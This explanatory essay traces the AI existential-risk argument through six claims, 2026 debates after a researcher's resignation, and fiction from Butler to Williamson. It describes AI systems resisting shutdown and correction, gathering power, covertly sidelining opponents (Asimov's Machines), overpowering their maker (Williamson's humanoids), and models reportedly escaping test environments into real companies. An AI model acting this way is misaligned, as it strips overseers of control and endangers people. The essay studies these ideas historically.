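# Did the AI existential-risk argument begin in 1990s futurism or in earlier science fiction and philosophy?

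## What is the argument, and what would it mean to say where it began?

The AI existential-risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity or permanently take control from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The argument usually concerns a superintelligence, a machine that far outdoes the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In 2023, leading scientists and executives in the field signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *TASRA*, a classification of the large-scale harms that AI might do, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) took the statement as a sign that concern had grown markedly and become coordinated.

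People disagree about where the argument began. Some trace it to the futurist circles of the 1990s, others to an 1863 newspaper article and the fiction that followed, and others to the founders of computing. They disagree partly because the argument has several parts, which may have originated at different times.

### The six claims

Writers put the argument in different ways, but most versions draw on these claims:

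1. The capability claim is that machines can come to outdo humans at nearly everything. A pocket calculator already beats any accountant at long division, and on this view the rest of the accountant's work differs from long division only in being harder to automate.
2. The speed claim is that once machines can design better machines, progress may outrun human control. Picture a workshop that uses its lathe to build a better lathe, and that one to build a better one still. An owner who looks in once a month finds more changed at every visit.
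3. The goal claim is that it is hard to give a machine goals whose full pursuit we would endorse. A ministry that pays schools by exam results gets better exam results, and may find that the schools have dropped music.
4. The power claim is that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gain resources and to stop anyone switching it off. One person is saving for a house and another for a trip round the world, yet both want money first, and neither will get there dead.
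5. The outcome claim is that humanity may therefore die out or lose control for good. A builder who clears a hedge to make a driveway has nothing against the sparrows nesting in it.
6. The stakes claim is that this loss outweighs nearly everything else, because of the vast future that would be forgone. Most people think a child's death worse than a ninety-year-old's because of the years the child would have had. The stakes claim extends that reasoning to a whole species.

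The other claims depend most on the capability claim. Without it, the goal claim may still be true but harmless. A thermostat with a badly chosen setting has the wrong goal, but it only makes the room stuffy. A critic who rejects the capability claim therefore doesn't need to dispute the others. The computer scientist Cal Newport's first point in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* is that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, cannot build superintelligent AI. Someone could accept that and still think others will build it later, though Newport's title goes further.

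The speed claim needs much less than the full capability claim. It needs only machines that are good at designing AI, and if they are good enough at that, they may develop the remaining capabilities themselves. Some forecasters accept the capability claim largely because they accept the speed claim. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, summarises one such forecast from the AI Futures Project. The group expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI company to arrive in 2027, and fears that such a system would then improve itself beyond anyone's control.

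The goal claim and the power claim are independent. A machine with perfectly chosen goals would still have reason to gather resources to pursue them, and we would welcome that. If the power claim were false, a machine with badly chosen goals would be a nuisance, but its owner could switch it off. Arguments for the outcome claim usually rely on both claims, and on the machine being capable enough for the combination to matter. Speed adds to the danger because it leaves people less time in which they might notice a mistake and correct it.

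Speed may not be necessary, however. Critch and Russell thought that most research on these risks assumed a single misaligned machine, one whose goals differ from what people want, and they wrote a story to show another route. In their story, companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Firms that keep humans in charge cannot match the prices of firms that do not, and they fail. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, until materials, construction, freight and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Each firm pursues a blend of profit, size and market share that its software learned by imitating human bosses. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on it too heavily to shut it down.

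No machine in that story rebels, and the change comes so gradually that nobody can organise against it. The story still relies on the goal claim, but applies it to an economy rather than to one machine. Like any story, it can show only that a route is coherent, not that it is likely. But it does show that refuting the speed claim would not be enough to refute the outcome claim.

The outcome claim is also about a chance, so the earlier claims do not have to be certain. Suppose someone gives even odds to the capability claim, to the goal claim if capability holds, and to the power claim if both hold, and expects disaster if all three do. Though they are undecided at every step, they should put the chance of disaster at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. But anyone who gives one of the three claims a one in a hundred chance ends with at most one per cent, however sure they are of the others.

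The stakes claim is a judgement of value, whereas the first five claims are about what machines will be like and what may happen to us. A person can accept those five and reject the stakes claim. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist can still be appalled by eight billion deaths, including their own and their children's. Someone else may care enormously about the long future but think the danger from AI slight, and give their money to pandemic prevention. An objection to the stakes claim therefore challenges one reason for ranking this danger above others, but does not affect how probable the danger is. Whether an early writer who held the first five claims already had "the argument" depends on whether one counts the stakes claim as part of it.

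### Three origin stories and three meanings of "began"

The origin story with the latest starting point is the one critics tell most often. In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, as Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)*. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and ordinary intelligence. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. On this account, the movements grew out of one another and share assumptions, and today's fear of AI came from the same circles that hoped technology would transform humanity.

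The literary history starts with Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth, and continues with Karel Čapek, whose early 1920s play *R.U.R.* depicted a robot revolt. The scientific history starts around 1950 with Alan Turing and continues with Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all mathematicians who worked on or near the first computers.

Many people combine the last two, as Critch and Russell do. Their history begins with the fiction writers Butler and Čapek, followed by warnings from Turing in 1951 and Wiener in 1960. Wiener located the danger in the difficulty of making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people really want. Good, in 1966, added rapid self-improvement that ends in a loss of control. Critch and Russell thus credit Wiener with what this report calls the goal claim and Good with the speed claim.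 Their next entry dates from 2001, so they skip the 1980s and 1990s, where Gebru and Torres look for the origin.

*History of AI Risk Thought*, a longer history by the contributor pedrochaves on a website for AI safety researchers, includes all three lines. It also starts with Butler and passes through Čapek, Turing and Good. But it dates the "modern era" of the subject to the early 1990s, when the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of self-improving machines and the extropians, a libertarian branch of transhumanism, took up the discussion on their mailing list. It then follows that discussion to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that formed in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The article doesn't suggest that these facts conflict, and they would conflict only if "began" had a single meaning.

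Where the argument "began" can mean at least three things. It can mean the first statement of a claim, such as the earliest text to say that machines will outdo us. It can mean the first complete argument, the earliest text to join the claims so that the others support the conclusion. Or it can mean the cause of today's movement, the person or thing without which there would now be no institutes, open letters or safety teams. Continental drift had beginnings of all three kinds, and their dates don't conflict. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius suggested in 1596 that the Americas had torn away from Europe and Africa, Alfred Wegener assembled a full case in 1912, and geologists accepted the idea in the 1960s after surveys of the sea floor.

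Each meaning of "began" requires different evidence. Identifying the first statement requires a dated text, and a single older text would disprove the finding. Identifying the first complete argument requires closer reading, because an author may state four of the claims together without drawing the conclusion. A causal claim requires letters, reading lists and records of who funded what, along with some view of what would have happened otherwise.

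Critch and Russell make a claim about priority when they write that the risk "was first recognized in fiction". Gebru and Torres mainly make a claim about causes, and there is evidence for it. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of a book by Yudkowsky and a colleague, James Ball (2025) grants that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder. This is a good reason to include the futurists in any account of how today's AI companies and their worries arose, but it has no bearing on whether Wiener made the goal claim in 1960.

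The accounts conflict in places. Only one text can be the first complete argument, and supporters of Good and of the 1990s futurists can each name a candidate. The causal history also depends on what the futurists had read. If they took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, who used the term for machines designing better machines at growing speed, then scientists such as Good are among the causes of today's movement. If they arrived at the idea independently, Good had it first but had little influence on the movement.

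### Why the dispute revived in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not call the companies' safety work fake.

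The following day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The figure is his personal judgement and concerns future systems. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he considered the current risks low.

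Between them, the Anthropic researchers covered five of the six claims. Coxon's posts, which Huamani (2026) quotes in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, predict self-improving, "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that will "acquire real power and resources". These predictions cover the capability and speed claims. They also come close to the power claim, but that claim is about what the systems would have reason to do, and Coxon was describing what they will be able to do. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, made the goal claim. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks wrote that nobody can reliably align these systems and that researchers have only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Marks also pointed to models that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into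 real companies without being asked. Those incidents are better evidence for the power claim than Coxon's prediction, but they fall well short of showing a general drive for resources.

Hubinger supplied the claim about the outcome. The claim about the stakes barely appeared. Coxon did say that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes", but the slogan was about the lives of people now living, and it could frighten people who did not care about the distant future.

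Little of this was new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. But the audience was now much larger. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes this partly to the public having already turned against data centres, and partly to a cascade of belief, in which each repetition makes a claim seem more plausible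 whatever the evidence. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

The message was old but had suddenly found a new audience, and within a week writers were asking who was behind it. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, said that Coxon had believed in AI doom before he worked at either company, and that a network of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had helped to publicise his resignation. According to pedrochaves, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel himself came out of the 1990s futurist discussions. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw what appeared to be a coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks". In late October Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, made a similar charge about the whole campaign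 for slower AI development, naming political action committees, charities and research groups.

Other writers went further back, to the community that the warners came from. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* pointed to rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, whom its author found both among the people building AI and among those warning about it. Yudkowsky was the founding figure of the rationalists, an internet community of the 2000s that set out to correct the biases in human thinking. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, even traces OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to that community. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, recounts its scandals and argues that they matter now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI.

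All of these are answers to the causal question, some of them on the scale of one week in September. If every allegation of coordination is correct, that would help explain why a hundred million people saw Coxon's post and only six million saw Leike's, but it would not change the date when the speed claim was first stated.

Other critics blame the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, had argued in April that cigarette makers sowed doubt about the science to hold off regulation, while AI firms flood the debate with future dangers. Coxon's case fits this badly, since he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. But his motives do not settle what the companies gain from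 such talk. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and is dismayed that so few journalists looked into where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Yet Ball also points out that Bostrom made the case in a book in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and describes the industry as exploiting a "long cultural history of narratives about 'intelligent machines'", a history more than a century older than any of the companies.

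## What did writers before the computer say about machines replacing us?

Histories of the argument often start with Samuel Butler, who emigrated from England to New Zealand in 1859, soon after leaving Cambridge, and farmed sheep there. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The letter is short and much stranger than the sentences people usually quote from it. Taylor and Dorin (2018) treat it as the start of the subject in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve.

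### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler starts with the lever, which he treats as the common ancestor of all machines, and compares it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Animals and plants have changed slowly by comparison. He then applies Darwin's theory to machines, arguing that "subservience to the use of man" determines which of them last, as natural selection does for living things. People buy the device that serves them best, makers copy it with small changes, and the others disappear. He suggests that watches may one day drive clocks to extinction.

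Selection of this kind should produce machines that are good for us, and at each step it does, but Butler worries about where the steps lead. As machines become more useful, more people spend their working lives feeding, mending and improving them, until it is hard to tell who is working for whom. This can happen without any machine planning it. For example, a mill owner buys a better loom for good reasons, hires three people to look after it, and soon could not go back to hand-weaving if he wanted to. Meanwhile, engineers keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thinks will do for them what intellect has done for us. He concludes that in the course of ages we will find that we are the inferior race.

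Modern summaries tend to stop about there. The publisher Urbanomic says in its profile *Samuel Butler* that he concluded the next step in evolution would be artificial intelligence. The blog Rough Type reposted the letter because of new predictions about our "coming servitude" to intelligent machines.

But Butler expected the servitude to be comfortable. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off tame than wild. He argued that we treat our animals well on the whole, and that machines would have the same reason to treat us well, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones. If humanity died out, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse" than the people of Britain would be if every other animal in the country died.

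This reassurance lasts only as long as the need does, and Butler saw that the need might end. He says that building new machines will always remain in our hands, but a few lines later he says that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since their owners would profit from it. He adds that machinery is already making machinery. The later history of the horse suggests how much depends on whether the need continues. By the letter's centenary, engines had taken over nearly all the work of horses in Britain and people kept far fewer horses, while dogs did better because people liked having them around.

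Butler's machines also have no desires. He describes their minds as being in "a state of perpetual calm", without avarice or ambition, and considers them morally superior to us in self-control. They come to dominate us without pursuing any goals, whereas people who worry about AI today usually fear a machine that pursues its goals too well.

He then calls for war to the death against the machines. He wants every machine of every sort destroyed and humanity returned to its primitive condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that our slavery has already begun. This makes his argument impossible to refute, because he treats even a refusal to destroy the machines as evidence for it. The demand also fits badly with his earlier description of the machines as kind masters, which is one reason to wonder how seriously he meant any of it.

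### *Erewhon*, and whether Butler meant it

Butler went back to England in 1864 and kept rewriting the letter. A London paper printed a longer version in 1865, and the longest, "The Book of the Machines", takes up three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator finds a remote country that has done what the letter demanded. About five hundred years earlier, a treatise against machines started a revolution and then a civil war, which is said to have halved the population before the anti-machinists won. The anti-machinists invented several new weapons during the war because their Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted on using every improvement in the art of war.

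The treatise is more carefully argued than the letter. Its writer asks us to imagine watching the young Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. Anyone watching would have sworn that it could never produce consciousness, and would have been wrong. So machines may yet become conscious, even though they show little consciousness now. The writer adds that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, that machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand, and that the world may last another twenty million. He then asks whether it would not be safer to forbid machines any further progress now.

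This shows only that nobody can rule out conscious machines, not that they are likely. Losing half the population is a great sacrifice to make to guard against something merely because nobody can rule it out.

In the later chapters, the partnership between people and machines becomes harmful to people. Taylor and Dorin quote passages in which machines live like parasites on human greed. Everyone who owns machines profits from better ones, so people put endless labour into making machines "breed". Since machines make the weak as powerful as the strong, people lose the strength they no longer need, and Butler's writer fears that the human body may become a vestige.

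Butler was mortified that some reviewers thought he was making fun of Darwin. In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, he called the takeover an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed "for mere fun". He said that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler that draws parallels between religion and nature. He had wanted to show how plausible an absurd idea can look when someone ingenious defends it. He had kept this quiet partly because his own book already contained as much religious heresy as it could hold, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the fun. A month later he said much the same in the preface to the second edition, without naming the book he was aiming at.

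Butler had a motive to play the theory down, since he was apologising to a man he revered. But the 1863 letter supports his account, because its claim that humanity would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines" seems meant as a joke. On the other hand, he worked on the piece on and off for nine years, which suggests it was more than a joke to him.

Butler came to believe a rival theory. In a second piece for *The Press*, in 1865, he treated machines as extra limbs that people have added to their bodies. On that view, a spade is no more likely to replace us than an arm is. He put a short version of the theory into *Erewhon*, and in his 1901 preface he wrote that it had led him to a theory of life that he thought "quite sound". He never gave a similar endorsement to the idea that machines would take over.

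*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book on self-reproducing machines, treats the speeches in *Erewhon* as Butler's own thinking because they grew out of his earlier articles. This is a weak reason, since Butler told Darwin that he had developed the idea for fun from the start. Most likely, Butler was the first to set out at length how machines might replace us, but did not believe that they would. He can still be credited with stating the idea first, even as a joke, but not with being the first person to warn about AI, because he disowned that fear.

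Butler also supplied an objection to his own letter. He based its case for machine supremacy on an analogy between machines and species, and he thought that arguments from analogy could make almost anything look plausible.

### Replacement, dependence and revolt

The novelist George Eliot wrote a darker version, in which machines do not become our kind masters. *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879) is a short comic dialogue in her last book. An optimist called Trost promises that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. The narrator, who has seen a device at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones, wonders what will be left for people to do. Trost answers, as Butler did, that machines depend on us: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator doubts this, because machines may come to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves, whether by design or by accident. Natural selection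 would then favour them, and people, already feeble from relying on machines for everything, would die out. The machines would have no grudge against us, as they would not be conscious, and the Earth would fill with intricate activity that nobody was there to enjoy.

Of the nineteenth-century works that Taylor and Dorin survey, Eliot's ends most plainly in human extinction. Butler thought that she had "cribbed" it from him. Taylor and Dorin reply in *Babbage Meets Darwin* that she knew Darwin and understood evolutionary theory well enough to have thought of it herself. Like Butler, she disowned the idea. When Trost loses his temper, her narrator admits that nobody really holds such views. He compares holding them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running away from an explosion.

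In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a worldwide Machine for food, air, music and conversation. A rebel called Kuno complains that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. It proceeds, he says, "but not to our goal", and it would let them die if it could work without them. Forster's narrator attributes the loss of control to specialisation rather than to any rivalry with the Machine. Each attendant knows his own duties well but hardly knows his neighbour's, and nobody alive understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, Kuno's mother complains to a committee, which promises to see to it, and in time she gets used to the noise. According to Taylor and Dorin, the apparatus that mends the Machine eventually falls into disrepair, and its failure brings the story to an apocalyptic end.

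The Machine's users die because they can no longer run it or live without it, not because it outwits them. They could have survived losing either ability alone. People lose control of the "production web" in Critch and Russell's story in much the same way, except that there the machinery kills them by continuing to work.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, gave English the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers made of a living substance, not metal, and their designer has left out everything that does not help with the work, including feelings. They revolt because the factory's chief physiologist secretly changes the formula to put feelings back. He does it for Helena Glory, who campaigns for the robots' welfare and wants them to be more like people. Only a few hundred robots become partly human, but they are enough to lead the rest, who already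 serve as soldiers and far outnumber humanity. The robots kill everyone on Earth except one builder, whom they spare because he is a worker.

Butler thought that machines would look after us because they could not reproduce without us. That dependence would protect us only if the machines understood it and acted on it. Čapek's robots cannot reproduce without a secret formula, yet they kill the scientist who might have reconstructed it. The best of them last about twenty years, so they have doomed themselves as well.

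*R.U.R.* is weaker evidence for a worry about badly chosen goals. The original robots do as their owners tell them, and the trouble starts when they acquire human resentments. Čapek was not trying to forecast robots in any case. After George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others had discussed the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to an online introduction to *R.U.R.*

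### Frankenstein and the golem

People sometimes trace the fear back further, to the golem of Jewish legend and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). *Frankenstein* appeared forty-five years before Butler's letter, and one passage, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* includes, belongs in this history. Victor Frankenstein stops making a mate for his creature because he fears that their children would be "a race of devils" that might multiply and make humanity's existence precarious. But the creature is flesh, and it turns on people because they have rejected it. Shelley gives no reason to think that artificial beings would keep improving until they surpassed us.

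A golem is a clay figure that a holy man brings to life, usually as a servant. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows a little every day, and its master must wipe a letter from its forehead while he can still reach it. One man waits until his golem is too tall. He orders it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he wipes away the letter, but the clay collapses and crushes him. In another tale, a golem told to fetch water keeps fetching it until it causes a flood.

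In the tale of the flood, a servant does harm by obeying too literally, an idea that is missing from Butler's letter. The tale of the boots is closer to Butler, since in both people may wait too long to get rid of what they made. But the golem is less intelligent than its master, it does not resist the man who wipes away the letter on its forehead, and the damage goes no further than a household or a town.

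### Which of the six claims were already there

Taylor and Dorin describe today's debate as continuing a conversation more than 150 years old. Some of the links are direct. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and Turing referred to Butler in 1951. The description fits two of the six claims well. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so a forgotten text in another language may fill some of the gaps in the other four.

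The capability claim is there from the beginning. Butler and Eliot both imagine machines that surpass us, but neither explains how a machine would come to think. The best early attempt at an explanation came from Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, who read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867 about a machine with a brain of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, a band between them tightened, so that the movement of one would later tend to set off the other. This would let the machine learn to associate things. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin quote his suggestion that a very powerful machine of this kind might discover laws that people had not. Marshall expected natural selection to give such machines sympathy and moral character. His paper had almost no readers before it was published in 1994.

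These works also contain the outcome claim. Humanity dies out in Eliot's dialogue, nearly dies out in Čapek's play, and permanently loses control in Butler's letter. Butler's outcome meets Bostrom's definition of an existential risk only if life as a well-kept pet is a drastic loss. Most people would say that it is, though Butler teases them for it.

Butler made only half of the speed claim. He stressed how fast machines change, but in his account people do the improving, so progress can go no faster than human engineers. Taylor and Dorin are therefore generous to Butler when they say they think his work and some later stories strongly foreshadow the singularity, Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. In their survey, machines that design their own successors appear only in magazine fiction from 1929 onwards.

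These writers barely make the goal claim. None of them asks whether a maker could state what he wanted precisely enough for a powerful machine to carry it out safely. The tale of the golem and the water is the closest in substance. Kuno's complaint in Forster's story uses the most similar wording, but nobody in the story gave the Machine a badly chosen goal.

The power claim appears only in fragments, none of them about a machine that reasons its way to power. The treatise in *Erewhon* describes a potato in a dark cellar that shows "a certain low cunning" in sending its shoots towards the light and taking what it can from its surroundings. Butler uses the potato to blur the line between mechanism and purpose, but does not say that machines would behave the same way. Marshall came closer to the power claim. He expected his machines to vary as they reproduced, and those best at supplying themselves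 with fuel to last longest. Resource-gathering machines might then become common, but through selection rather than the machines' own reasoning.

The stakes claim is absent, although the ideas it draws on already existed. Butler's treatise mentions that the world may last another twenty million years, but to suggest how far machines might develop, not how much humanity stands to lose. Eliot's narrator pictures a planet with nobody left to enjoy it, but does not weigh that loss against others. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined a vast human future, with people spreading among the stars in self-reproducing globes. But he expected people to keep artificial life under control, and Taylor and Dorin quote nothing from him that treats machines as a threat to that future.

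## Did twentieth-century science fiction contain the argument, or only the fear?

The literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin wrote in *Computers in Fiction* (2000) that stories in which intelligent machines replace people were "quite commonplace" by the 1930s. In a 1926 story, a metal brain builds an army of giant robots. In another, from 1929, machines take over every human activity and eventually eliminate the species. The fear is therefore easy to find. To make an argument as well, an author has to give the machines a reason for what they do that real machines might also have.

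Most early writers assumed the capability claim. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *AI*, they thought intelligence would follow once engineers had built a robot or computer, and few novels since have explained in detail how to create an intelligent one. Fiction is more interesting on the other five claims.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, thought that some stories had stated those claims very early. His timeline of new ideas about dangerous AI up to 1993, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), credited several to novels and magazine stories. But he described the plots in much later vocabulary, including two terms, "perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn", from a book by Bostrom that had not yet been published. Someone who already knows such a concept can easily see it in a plot that only resembles it.

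### Campbell's machines and their successors

Muehlhauser lists John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) alongside Butler's letter, under the heading of machine intelligence as an existential risk. The story doesn't belong there, because aliens cause the extinction. In 2538, machines happily do all the necessary work, and the human population has shrunk from nearly ten billion to two million. Aliens then arrive with beams that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. The machines fight hard to save their makers but fail, and humanity dies out.

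The story does contain a clear version of the speed claim. To find a weapon, the machines spend a day pooling their knowledge in a new machine called F-1, which immediately builds F-2 and burns out its generators in the process. F-2 says that F-1 is not worth repairing because "my type is better", dissolves it, and starts building others. Roal, one of the last two men, explains that machines can change themselves overnight, while people need thousands of years. Muehlhauser's earliest entry for machines that build better machines is a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, sixteen years after Campbell's story. Campbell was probably not the first either, since Taylor and Dorin found the idea in magazine fiction from 1929.

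The machine F-2 also briefly struggles to control something it has made. It builds a power plant and uses it to create a small sphere of pure force. The sphere tells F-2, "You, of matter, are inefficient", adds that it can exist quite alone, and fires. F-2 dodges, destroys the sphere with the power plant and makes a second sphere, which is friendly and points out that F-2 had nearly destroyed everything.

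F-2 gets another try only because it still has the more powerful weapon. Campbell never explains why one sphere is hostile and the next is kind. People who make the goal claim consider this the hard part, but in the story it is a matter of luck. Campbell also doesn't present the end of humanity as a disaster. Roal calls man a parasite who would have held the machines back, and says it is better this way.

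### Asimov's laws

Campbell later edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, which published Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" in 1942. The story was the first to state Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* gives in full. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people, unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the others.

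In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their station from overheating. They give the order casually, so he gives it little weight. Because Speedy was expensive, his makers have also strengthened his instinct to protect himself. There is something dangerous near the selenium, and he walks towards it until this instinct balances the order. Though no part of him is broken, he then circles at that distance, talking nonsense, while the engineers run out of time. One of them walks out into the deadly heat so that the law against letting people come to harm overrides both the order and Speedy's instinct to protect himself.

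This is a small example of the goal claim, because sensible rules combine to produce a result nobody wanted in a situation the people who wrote them had not imagined. But the engineers understand the rules well enough to use them to get out of trouble, and the damage would not have spread beyond one station.

Asimov went much further in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which computers called the Machines run the world's economy. When small errors start to appear, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they are deliberate, and that the Machines are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of influence. The Machines have extended the first law from individual people to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they protect themselves first.

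That is the power claim, along with the reasoning for it. Asimov's third law requires robots to protect themselves, but it ranks below the other two, whereas the Machines put their own survival first for humanity's sake. Calvin is content with this, which may be why people seldom remember the story as a warning. Muehlhauser includes the story only in a list of further reading. He credits the idea behind the power claim, later called "convergent instrumental goals", to a novel from 1977.

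### Harm without malice

In Murray Leinster's comic story *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to a central store of knowledge called the tank. A manufacturing accident produces one logic, Joe, that makes the whole system answer any question it can. People ask how to get rich quickly, murder their wives and impose their favourite social system, and the logics tell them. The narrator insists that Joe only "wanted to work good", and the logics treat planning a poisoning as the same kind of problem as finding a cube root.

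In Leinster's story, a technician refuses to shut down the tank because civilisation has forgotten how to run without it, the same dependence Forster described in 1909. The narrator solves the problem by asking the system where the faulty logic, Joe, is located, then carrying Joe down to his own cellar. Joe would have withheld the address if he had reasoned that he couldn't answer questions from a cellar. The story illustrates the goal claim, but it ends happily only because Joe never reasons as the power claim predicts.

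Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* appeared in John Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947. Above the opening lines, the magazine summed up the story's moral, which was that machines did good by serving and obeying mankind but destroyed it by protecting it.

A scientist called Sledge made a discovery that led to a war and ruined his planet. To make amends, he builds robots called humanoids, controlled by one central brain, whose single Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Politicians and adventurers have already asked him for unrestricted robots to loot other worlds, so he takes the reasonable precaution of designing the brain so that nobody can tamper with the directive.

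The humanoids spread from planet to planet and reach the town of Two Rivers, where a man called Underhill sells inferior robots. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property. They take over driving because it kills people. They remove Underhill's tools because they are dangerous, and won't give him wooden building blocks because wood splinters. They fit doors and windows that only a humanoid can open. His wife loses her kitchen, needles, sweets and any novel with unhappy characters. On Sledge's planet they have already forbidden science because laboratories can produce new dangers.

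The humanoids are right about nearly all the facts, since wood does splinter and drivers do crash, but their directive leaves out freedom. A machine that values safety and gives freedom no weight will take away every kitchen knife to prevent one cut in a billion meals. The directive does include the word "obey", but the humanoids rank obedience below protection. Asimov's laws do the same, and their clause about harm through inaction, taken literally, would entitle a robot to stop anyone from climbing a mountain. According to Troynovant, Williamson's directive makes the same basic points as the Three Laws.

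When the humanoids notice that people have become miserable, they treat the unhappiness with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery, because Sledge built their brain to ensure happiness as well as safety. After surgery, a man who came to shoot Sledge would probably pass any test of happiness the humanoids applied. He leaves the operating room with a silly grin, whispering that he likes the humanoids because they make people happy.

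"Perverse instantiation" means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that the person who set it would hate, so Muehlhauser describes this story accurately. He also credits Williamson with the idea that human values are complex and fragile, meaning that they have many parts and that leaving one out can ruin the result. The story supports this well too, because when Sledge sees what he has done, he wants to change the directive so that people can work, play, risk their lives and live with the consequences. But Williamson shows only one short rule going wrong, while the general idea is that any short rule will. A reader could conclude that Sledge should have added a clause about freedom.

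When Sledge tries to change the directive, the humanoids overpower and exile him. He had exempted himself from their interference, but they rank that exemption below the directive as well. This resembles the power claim, except that Sledge designed the brain to resist such changes, so the humanoids did not have to work out for themselves that a machine with a new goal would no longer pursue the old one.

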